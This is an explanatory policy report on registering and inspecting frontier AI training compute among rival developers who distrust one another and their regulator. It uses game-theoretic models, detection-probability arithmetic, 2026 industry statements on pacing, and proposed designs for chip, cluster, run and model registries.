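# Registering and inspecting frontier AI training compute when developers distrust one another

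## Training compute, registries and inspections: the basics

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through the hardware it needs. Under one family of proposals for the largest systems, the owners of very large groups of AI chips enter them in an official registry, and inspectors may then check what the chips are doing. These proposals rely on the physical scale of frontier training, which takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, an industrial building to hold them and as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes use. Counting chips is the easier part. It is much less clear whether such a scheme can work when the companies expect one another to cheat and some of them deny that the regulator has any right to inspect them.

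### Clusters, runs and registries

Training is the stage at which a model learns from a large body of data. It consists of a very large number of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Hardware speed is a separate quantity, measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s.

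A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one large model together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a node as a single computer, often with several AI chips, a cluster as a group of linked nodes, and a data centre as the facility that supplies clusters with power and cooling. One data centre can therefore hold several clusters, used by different companies. Some systems are also spread across several data centres, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster broadly enough to include them.

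A training run is one continuous use of a cluster to train a model. Its compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the time they ran, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved in practice. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An outsider who knows the number and type of chips and the hours they ran, and assumes a utilisation, can work out what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, a ceiling on the computation the user could have done. The same chips over the same month could have carried out one large training run, several small ones, or none at all if the company was using them for inference, which means answering customers' queries with a finished model.

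A registry is an official record of clusters that lists each one's owner, capacity and location. Owners must keep this information up to date. An undeclared cluster is one that meets the registry's criteria but does not appear in it.

### Why compute is the proposed object of oversight

AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the input a government can most easily get hold of, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. This matters only because frontier models are expensive to train. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Developers kept paying for it because larger runs reliably produced more capable models.

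Large compute clusters are detectable because they need large buildings, cooling equipment, permits and a grid connection. But Sastry and colleagues accept that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to notice. Finding a data centre also reveals little about the models inside it, since most data centres do other kinds of computing too.

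Excludability is the most secure of the three properties. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access to it, and while one company is using the chip, another cannot. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Hardware is easier to measure than the compute used to train a particular model. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which is reasonable for hardware, since an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. But they also note that methods for measuring the compute behind a model are not fully standardised. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project used on the way to the final system,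 and raises the difficult case of two models that differ only by a little extra training on a shared base. A registry of clusters relies on measuring hardware, while a duty to declare training runs relies on measuring the compute behind each model.

Of the words in that quotation, "verified" has the least support. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. The company that holds the chips can easily measure compute. Most of the difficulty in these schemes lies in measuring it from outside, as a rival or regulator must.

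TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so there are few places a large cluster's hardware can come from. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and some narrow models with dangerous uses need little compute. Oversight of large clusters will miss those models. The argument for overseeing large clusters is that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, tend to appear first in the models with the largest training runs.

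### Who distrusts whom

Distrust enters a scheme of this kind through three relationships: between one developer and another, between developers and their regulator, and between states.

A developer that reports its large runs honestly, or holds back from them, loses ground if a rival does neither, and it cannot see what happens in the rival's data centres. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a commercially driven race to the bottom and called for slower progress in capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI also said that development should slow. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) nonetheless listed competition, profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to any coordinated effort. Agreeing on the aim also did not let these companies see what the others were doing. To address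 this distrust, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute and that an outside auditor check the figures. The remaining risks they name include deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to a company's own leaders.

Developers and regulators distrust each other. Heim and colleagues doubt that self-reporting is reliable, because companies have growing reasons to obscure the results. More broadly, Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Developers, in turn, have reasons to be wary of inspection. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information, and the concentration of power, among the risks of compute governance, and an inspectorate with access to every frontier cluster would create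 both risks. Some developers may go further and reject the regulator's legal power, standards or fairness. A regulator has disputed authority when a substantial share of the companies it regulates do so.

The current arrangement in the United States largely avoids this conflict. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported in December that six companies that had signed an accord with the administration had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a review of compliance by an independent board committee by the end of January 2027. A company that hires its own auditor need not admit an inspector it distrusts, but its rivals gain little assurance as a result. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had moved on to proposing principles for legislation.

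Much of the research on verification focuses on rivalry between states, above all the United States and China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board presents verification as a way to lower the risk of an AI arms race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by Washington and Beijing limit training compute, and makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to record the data passing in and out of a cluster, and takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START arms-control treaty as possible models. Domestic verification has received less attention. The AI Futures Project, which had already published an international plan, describes its domestic ideas in *How to pace the US frontier* as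 less polished and the product of "the better part of a week".

This report concerns distrust among developers and between developers and their regulator, so the work on treaties has to be used selectively. Some of it should transfer well. Ansari separates commercial adversaries from nation-states, and a company normally has fewer means of defeating a tamper-evident seal than an intelligence service has, so a measuring device too weak for a treaty might be good enough for a domestic rule. The domestic case is harder in another respect, because a developer may be subject to a rule it opposed from the start, whereas states that sign a treaty have consented to its inspections.

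### Four developers and one rule

In a simple example, four rival developers work in one country under one regulator. A new rule requires them to register any cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 FLOP/s and to declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Both thresholds appeared in US Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. The EU AI Act imposes additional duties at a lower training threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Each developer suspects that the others would use an unregistered cluster if they could get away with it, and at least one disputes the regulator's authority.

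A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it represents numbers, so the rule has to specify a number format. The example uses dense 16-bit operations, where "dense" excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for data containing many zeros. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs just under 10^15 of these operations per second, so the registration threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Analysts convert other hardware to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* makes that conversion with 8-bit speeds where the chip supports them, so its figures may differ from a 16-bit count.

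Suppose one of the four devotes a cluster of exactly this size to a single run, at 40% utilisation. The cluster then delivers 0.4 × 10^20, or 4 × 10^19, operations per second, and the time it needs to reach the declaration threshold is:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

At 30% utilisation the run would take about 39 days, and at 50% about 23. A regulator that visited each site once every three months could miss the run entirely. At 50% utilisation, three consecutive runs would fit between two visits. Proof that arrives in the third month may support a fine, but the model will already have been trained. In this report, detection probability therefore means the chance that someone discovers a violation early enough for others to respond.

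A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be hard to overlook. Sastry and colleagues put the consumption of a standard eight-H100 system at 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would draw about 128 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. They also cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A regulator could work through a list of that length, but would need more than a site's size to establish what it is used for.

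The threshold is modest compared with what developers now have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic had more than 1 million, though the Anthropic figure is less certain. OpenAI's total would be enough for seventeen clusters at the threshold. Epoch also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a registry might well contain many large clusters on which nobody is training a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so the firm that must register a cluster will often be different from the firm that must declare a run on it. The basic example assumes that each developer owns the clusters it uses.

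### Four questions for a working system

To hold the four developers to this rule, a system must determine which clusters exist and what they are used for, and specify who may inspect them and what happens after a violation.

A registry lists only the compute that owners declare, so someone has to search for the rest. The treaty literature treats this as a separate problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, for example, covers how declared compute is used but not how to prevent undeclared compute. Yet even a perfect check on registered clusters achieves little if a developer can move its training run to an unregistered one.

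Finding out what a cluster is used for requires workload verification, which means checking that the cluster is running what its operator says it is. Billing records can show that a run above 10^26 FLOP was possible, but it is harder to establish whether the run took place. Missed violations and false alarms both do harm. A method with a high false-alarm rate, meaning that it often flags permitted activity as a violation, would soon give the four developers a fair complaint against the regulator.

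Inspection rights entitle an inspector to enter a site, take measurements or demand records, within stated limits. Heim and colleagues would give much of this work to cloud companies, which already hold usage data on their customers. This is less reassuring when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as at Google, or have an exclusive partnership. The main alternative is managed access, in which inspectors check compliance under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

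Heim and colleagues describe responses to a violation that range from fines and reduced computing capacity to a complete loss of access. Any of these could hurt a developer that depends on rented chips. But a developer that owns its clusters can keep them running until someone with recognised power orders it to stop, and if it rejects the regulator's authority, it will probably also reject the finding of a violation.

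## When developers who distrust one another would comply

Whether one of the four developers obeys the rule depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and on what it would do if it were certain they would obey. Some developers might be content to stay within the limits unless they fear that others will break them. Others might intend to break them anyway, because a secret training run is worth most when everyone else holds back. Inspectors who can show that the rivals are obeying will reassure a fearful developer, but this evidence will not restrain an opportunistic one and may even encourage it to cheat.

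### Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a name for each situation. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each player prefers restraint as long as the others show it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the others do.

The tables below show both games for two developers. A developer complies by registering all its clusters and declaring all its large runs, and cheats by training on a cluster hidden from the regulator. Each cell lists the developer's own payoff first and its rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

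Assurance game:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the 3 and the 2 have changed places, because the games differ in whether a developer values a secret lead more than shared restraint. In both games, the worst outcome for a developer is to comply alone, and both developers would rather that everyone complied than that everyone cheated. A developer might value restraint more if it believes that a rushed model could cause a disaster that would harm it too.

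Let p be a developer's estimate of the probability that its rival complies. In the assurance game, complying has an average payoff of 3p, and cheating has an average payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 3p ≥ p + 1, or p ≥ 1/2. An inspector who raises the developer's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore changes its decision from cheating to complying without threatening it.

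In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival complies with probability p, a developer can expect to earn 2p by complying and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, by cheating. Cheating earns 1 more at every value of p, so a developer would still cheat even with proof that its rival was complying. Information alone therefore cannot secure compliance in this game.

Information does not always solve the assurance game either. Universal cheating is stable there too, since a developer that starts complying while its rival cheats reduces its own payoff from 1 to 0. If inspectors report that the rival is cheating, the developer will stop complying sooner. Information helps when both developers are willing to comply and only doubt about each other prevents them.

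### How much trust four developers need

With three rivals, the same payoffs apply if a single cheat removes the benefit of restraint for everyone. Complying then earns 3 if all three rivals comply and 0 if any of them cheats, while cheating earns 2 if all three comply and 1 otherwise. To comply, the developer now needs to believe there is at least a 1/2 probability that all three will comply.

Compliance takes more trust than it seems to. Suppose a developer thinks each of its three rivals has a 0.8 chance of complying, and treats their decisions as independent. The chance that all three comply is 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is barely enough for the developer to comply. If each rival's chance were 0.75, the chance that all three comply would be 0.42, and the developer would cheat even though it thinks each rival will probably comply. The break-even chance for each rival is about 0.79 with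 three rivals and about 0.93 with nine.

Both assumptions behind these figures are open to question. Rivals that watch one another may well make the same choice. If all three always did, the chance that all comply would be 0.8; if no two ever cheated at the same time, which is the least favourable case, it would be 0.4. If the harm grew gradually with the number of cheats, less trust would be enough. But some in the industry think that a single violator could do great damage. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei argued in his second essay that one company's failure to comply could endanger the public, and that compliance should therefore be compulsory, as it is in aviation.

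The required trust also depends on the payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, compared the expected value of cooperating and defecting for any set of payoffs. Where a developer prefers to comply if the others do, their comparison gives this threshold:

p ≥ (all cheat − comply alone) ÷ [(all comply − cheat alone) + (all cheat − comply alone)]

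The payoffs above give a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 1/2. If complying alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 1/3, and trust of about 0.69 in each of three rivals would be enough. Askell and colleagues call a small loss from complying alone "low exposure." A rule could reduce exposure by releasing every developer from its limits once the regulator finds one of them cheating, provided the regulator detects the cheating quickly.

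### Detection and penalties

A prisoner's dilemma needs something that makes cheating worth less. Let G be a developer's gain from an undetected violation and L its loss if the regulator catches it, both measured against what it would have had by complying. Let q be the detection probability, which covers only early discovery. If the discovery also stops the run, the violator gets G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q. The violation does not pay when:

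(1 − q)G ≤ qL, or q ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, G is 1 whatever the rivals do. If a developer loses 4 by being caught, the regulator needs a detection probability of 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. If the developer loses only 0.25, the regulator needs 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. The regulator therefore has to offset weak enforcement with better detection, but the probability of detection cannot exceed 1.

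This has a large advantage over reassurance for developers that distrust one another, because once the condition holds, each does better by complying even if it expects every rival to cheat. Developers may then come to trust one another, because each knows that the others face the same odds.

Nobody has measured G or L for a frontier developer, so the figures show how the quantities trade off, not how large a fine should be. All three are also the developer's own estimates, so it cannot be deterred by a detection method it has never heard of, even one that might catch it, or by a penalty it expects to escape. If a developer disputes the authority to impose a penalty of 4 and thinks the penalty has a one-in-sixteen chance of surviving its legal challenge, the penalty counts as 0.25, and the required detection probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

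False alarms also weaken deterrence, because developers that comply can still be penalized. If a compliant developer has a chance f of suffering the same loss by mistake, the condition becomes q ≥ (G + fL) ÷ (G + L). With f at 0.1, the required q rises from 0.2 to 0.28 under the heavy penalty and from 0.8 to 0.82 under the light one. Severe penalties reduce the detection a regulator needs but make it more important to avoid false alarms.

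The type of game affects how much inspection is needed. In the assurance game, a developer that assigns a probability of 0.4 to all its rivals complying expects to gain only 0.2 by cheating. With L at 0.25, a detection probability of 0.44 is enough to deter it, compared with 0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma. Modest monitoring may therefore be sufficient for developers that would cheat only because they fear their rivals will.

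### Why late detection counts for little

The condition above holds only if discovery takes the gain away. Proof that arrives after a run like the 29-day one in the earlier example has ended comes too late to do this, because the developer already has its model. If the developer keeps the gain G and also incurs L, a violation stops being worthwhile only when qL ≥ G, or q ≥ G ÷ L.

| Loss if caught, with a gain of 1 | Detection probability needed if discovery removes the gain | Detection probability needed if the violator keeps the gain |
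|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | No probability is enough |

A heavy penalty deters developers almost as well when it comes late, but a light penalty that comes late does not deter them at all. Early discovery therefore matters most to regulators whose authority is disputed, because they will often have only light penalties to rely on.

Late punishment does little for rivals that held back, since a fine does not return the months they lost. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei saying that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Evidence that arrives three months after a violation could therefore come too late to protect all of a typical lead.

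Repeated dealings may deter cheating, because rivals can respond by abandoning their own restraint. Askell and colleagues point out that such threats can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. With the payoffs above, a developer that cheats gets 3 a month instead of 2 until its rivals find out, and 1 a month instead of 2 from then on. The threat therefore works only if the months after discovery matter to the developer, in total, at least as much as the months before.

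If a developer values each month 90% as much as the month before, discovery within six months is soon enough to deter it from cheating. If it values each month only 75% as much, perhaps because it sees a one-in-four chance every month that somebody will take an unassailable lead, discovery has to come within two months. Askell and colleagues make the same point more generally, warning that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game. Faster AI research would thus give inspectors less time to discover cheating, so they might have to visit more often. Retaliation of this kind, even when justified, means that everyone abandons the limits the rule was supposed to secure.

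### Could more information make the race worse?

In the cases so far, knowing more about rivals either helped or made no difference, but it can also be harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and in that model the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own.

In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity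 of 1 a rival's success is as bad for that team as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by reducing safety when μ is small.

For four teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 20% | 39% |
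| μ = 4, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 22% |
| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 75% | 84% | 80% |

When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. It can be careful when it is far ahead, but it cuts precautions to stay in front when a rival is close behind. It is always safest when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. Publishing all capabilities is usually less safe than letting each team know only its own, though the reverse can be true when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the last row.

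This result is a problem for a registry, because a public list of clusters with their owners and capacities would let every developer see how much compute its rivals have. American developers are only a few months apart, so they may be in the kind of close race in which such knowledge does the most harm.

The information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is about capability. The model has no rules or inspectors, and no team learns whether another has kept a promise. Askell and colleagues, who are concerned with promises, argue that when a company shows what it intends and what it is doing, others have more reason to expect it to cooperate and to cooperate in return. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that close competition makes developers take more risks, so the two papers conflict less than they appear to. A regulator could act on both by keeping capacity figures confidential and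 publishing only whether each developer had complied. This would still reveal something about capability, since a finding that nobody has exceeded 10^26 FLOP would give an upper limit for every rival's largest run.

The table's safest column, in which developers don't know their own capabilities, also no longer applies. Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers in 2013 were close to that position because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier companies now advertise their positions in public rankings. Freedom Bunker, for example, mentions Google's claim that its Gemini 4 Neon model leads one index of coding ability. With a registry, rivals would learn more about one another's hardware, but they already know a good deal about how well one another's models perform.

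The model also has a single finish line, and each team sets its own precautions without any agreement. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which developers could deal with one another repeatedly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape the race to the bottom by making agreements, and they warn that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need. Their result is a good reason to be careful about publishing capacity, but it gives little reason to do without inspections.

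The reply has weaknesses too. Askell and colleagues treat cooperation as all or nothing and assume that each company understands what the others are doing, though they acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement. A FLOP threshold is more definite than a promise to develop AI responsibly, but only if outsiders can measure the FLOP. Their closest evidence comes from other industries. They report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. This may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions, which would suggest that sharing information worked better when backed by deterrence.

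### What developers said in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By the time thezvi wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

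The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took this as evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. But slowing down alone is also the worst outcome for a company in an assurance game. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would still want to race ahead after all its rivals had credibly agreed to stop, and the letter's complaint about competition does not show whether it would.

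Company leaders set similar conditions on their own restraint. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, becoming the first frontier developer to do so, according to Axios. In September, Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach. In an essay that same month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but that limiting the rate of progress would require coordination across the industry. Some forms of that coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

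Altman agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators as well, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also supported it, but he doubted that research itself would slow. He thought companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. A developer that delays its releases while training at full speed gives its rivals little reason to train less.

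By November the proposals were more specific. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Altman endorsed the idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). OpenAI later argued that common standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

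Anthropic's position gives a rough measure of how much more a developer would accept if the law bound its rivals too. The company adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommended that Congress impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers, roughly four to six times as long, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

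Developers in an assurance game would make these statements, but so would a developer that planned to cheat. Such a developer still gains if its rivals comply, earning 2 instead of 1 in the assurance game and 3 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it has reason to encourage them. Support for legislation doesn't distinguish the two games either, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer universal compliance to universal cheating and would welcome a rule that bound them all. Developers may also have other motives. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

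Actions that set a company back are better evidence. OpenAI said that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither game predicts that a company would hold back alone. The most likely explanation is that a short delay hurts a company far less than full compliance with a strict rule would, and can bring some benefits. Amodei says that many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice when they heard this.

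Outsiders could not check Anthropic's delay, however. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, noted that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the actual one. The post still accepted that there had been some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk made the claim more credible, which is a small example of deterrence.

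Not every developer slowed down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. There was no agreement for Google to break, but a developer estimating whether all its rivals would hold back could hardly have ignored these releases.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. A version of that question would distinguish the two games. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, would disappear if they paused too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would remain. According to Diario TI, he also prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, so his support for slower progress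 does not amount to support for a compute rule.

The statements therefore suggest that the most vocal developers are in an assurance game, at least for modest limits, but they don't show that any of them would keep to a strict limit. They are also little evidence of how developers that made no such pledge would act. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they recommend work on verification now so that parties that distrust one another could make agreements later.

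A regulator would be wise to assume that at least one of the four developers will cheat if it can. Suppose another developer is willing to comply, and puts the chance of compliance at 0.9 for each of two rivals but only 0.3 for the third. The chance that all three comply is then 0.24, and the willing developer will cheat too. If better detection or heavier penalties raised its estimate for the third rival to 0.9, the chance that all three comply would be 0.73, and the willing developer would comply without any threat against itself.

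## What a registry records and which clusters it covers

A developer can judge whether its rivals are complying only if someone keeps a record that others can check. The rule for the four developers uses two records, one of clusters and one of training runs. Other proposals would list individual chips or finished models instead. An entry in one of these lists may be accurate and still reveal nothing about what a rival most wants to know.

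### Chips, clusters, runs and models

| Registry of | Who reports | What an accurate entry shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, sellers and owners | Who holds which hardware | Whether the chips work together, and on what |
| Clusters | Owners and operators of data centres | Who could carry out a large run, and where | Whether anyone did |
| Training runs | Developers, cloud companies or both | What a developer says it is training, and at what scale | Whether the description is true |
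| Models | Developers, before release | Which models are in public use, and who answers for them | Models that stay inside the company |

In 2023 the magazine Asterisk described how a chip registry could work. Fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide can make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already mark each chip with a number that is hard to remove. The registry would match every number to an owner, update the entry at each sale, and track damaged and retired chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, which would also carry out surprise audits. Convergence Analysis, a research group, has evaluated a possible US requirement to register high-end chips and report transfers. The Chip Security Act was before Congress in April 2026, when Chatham House published *AI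 export controls are not the best bargaining chip*. The Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations.

A chip list cannot show whether an owner uses its chips for one training run or a hundred small projects. The list would be useful to the four developers mainly as a cross-check. If a manufacturer's records show 150,000 chips sold to a company whose cluster entries add up to 120,000, the regulator knows that 30,000 are unaccounted for, though not where they are.

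A registry of training runs comes closer to what rivals worry about. Asterisk suggests that the developer, the data centre or both should register a run before it starts, since reports from both could be compared. The burden would be small because, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so once or twice a year. But a run leaves little for an outsider to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-detail log in which a data centre records whether each job was training or inference, which model and project it served, and how large it was. An operator could probably fake such a log. A full training transcript, with saved copies of the model and everything needed to repeat the run, would be much stronger evidence, but it would contain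 the developer's most valuable secrets.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for a registry of models. Developers would report a model's size, training compute, training data, general architecture, hardware, security measures and test results, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Registration would not be a licence, but business customers would have to check that the models they use are registered, so an unregistered model would lose its business customers.

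That pressure works only on models for sale. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public release but no earlier, because they think earlier reports would be less reliable and would burden developers with registering models they never release. They accept that a model can do harm before release. This gap is serious for rivals because a developer could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, use it only to speed up its own research, and never have to register it. A model registry may protect the public after release, but it cannot support the rule in the example, which requires a list of clusters and declarations of runs, both checked against chip sales.

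### What a cluster entry should contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, would have states report the location of each cluster, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the connections between them. Because different companies may own, operate and rent the same hardware, a domestic registry also needs to record the beneficial owner (whoever ultimately controls the company named on the deeds), the operator and the large tenants.

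| Field | What the entry gives | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and beneficial owner | The company that holds title, and whoever controls it | Company registers for the first; often only internal records for the second |
| Operator | The company that runs the site | Permits and supply contracts |
| Large tenants | Each major customer, with its affiliates | The cloud company's billing records |
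| Location | Address and coordinates | Satellite images or a visit |
| Chip types and counts | Models, numbers and serial numbers | Manufacturers' sales records, then a count on site |
| Network bandwidth | Speed of links within the site and to other sites | Inspection of the equipment |
| Power capacity | Grid connection and on-site generation | Utility and permit records |
| Date of last change | When any other field last changed | Delivery records and earlier entries |

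Location and power are the easiest entries to check without the owner's help. Power also limits how many chips an owner can plausibly claim to run. At the consumption of the standard H100 system described earlier, 25,000 chips need about 32 megawatts before cooling, so a site with a 32-megawatt supply cannot be running 50,000 of them. The limit that power places on computing capacity is reliable only if the registered chip type is correct, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity.

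Bandwidth is harder to check and easier to change, since technicians can rearrange cables after an inspector leaves. Executive Order 14110 covered clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking bandwidth, as Ansari describes. An owner with enough chips could avoid such a test by keeping the links slow. The draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or are networked to work together. It counts memory as well as speed, to prevent developers from spreading a run across small groups of chips. The treaty's definition is better for developers that distrust one another, because chips in the same building still count as a cluster after someone disconnects the cables.

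The treaty requires owners' governments to update the register every 90 days. That is too slow for the four developers, because a 29-day run like the one in the earlier example could start and finish between updates. The treaty's requirement of 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips would be more useful. A domestic registry could likewise require a new entry before an owner adds significant capacity or a new large tenant moves in. The treaty also counts broken and surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so an owner cannot remove chips from the count by declaring them scrap.

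### Matching the cluster threshold to the run threshold

Under the two thresholds in the example, a developer could break the declaration rule on a cluster it never had to register. A cluster of 25,000 H100s has only a quarter of the speed that triggers registration, yet at 40% utilisation it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days.

The draft treaty avoids this by deriving its cluster threshold from its limit on training runs. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s, at 8-bit speeds and 50% utilisation, would need two years to reach the prohibited level. On the same assumptions, a run threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher, would require registering any cluster above 1,600 H100s.

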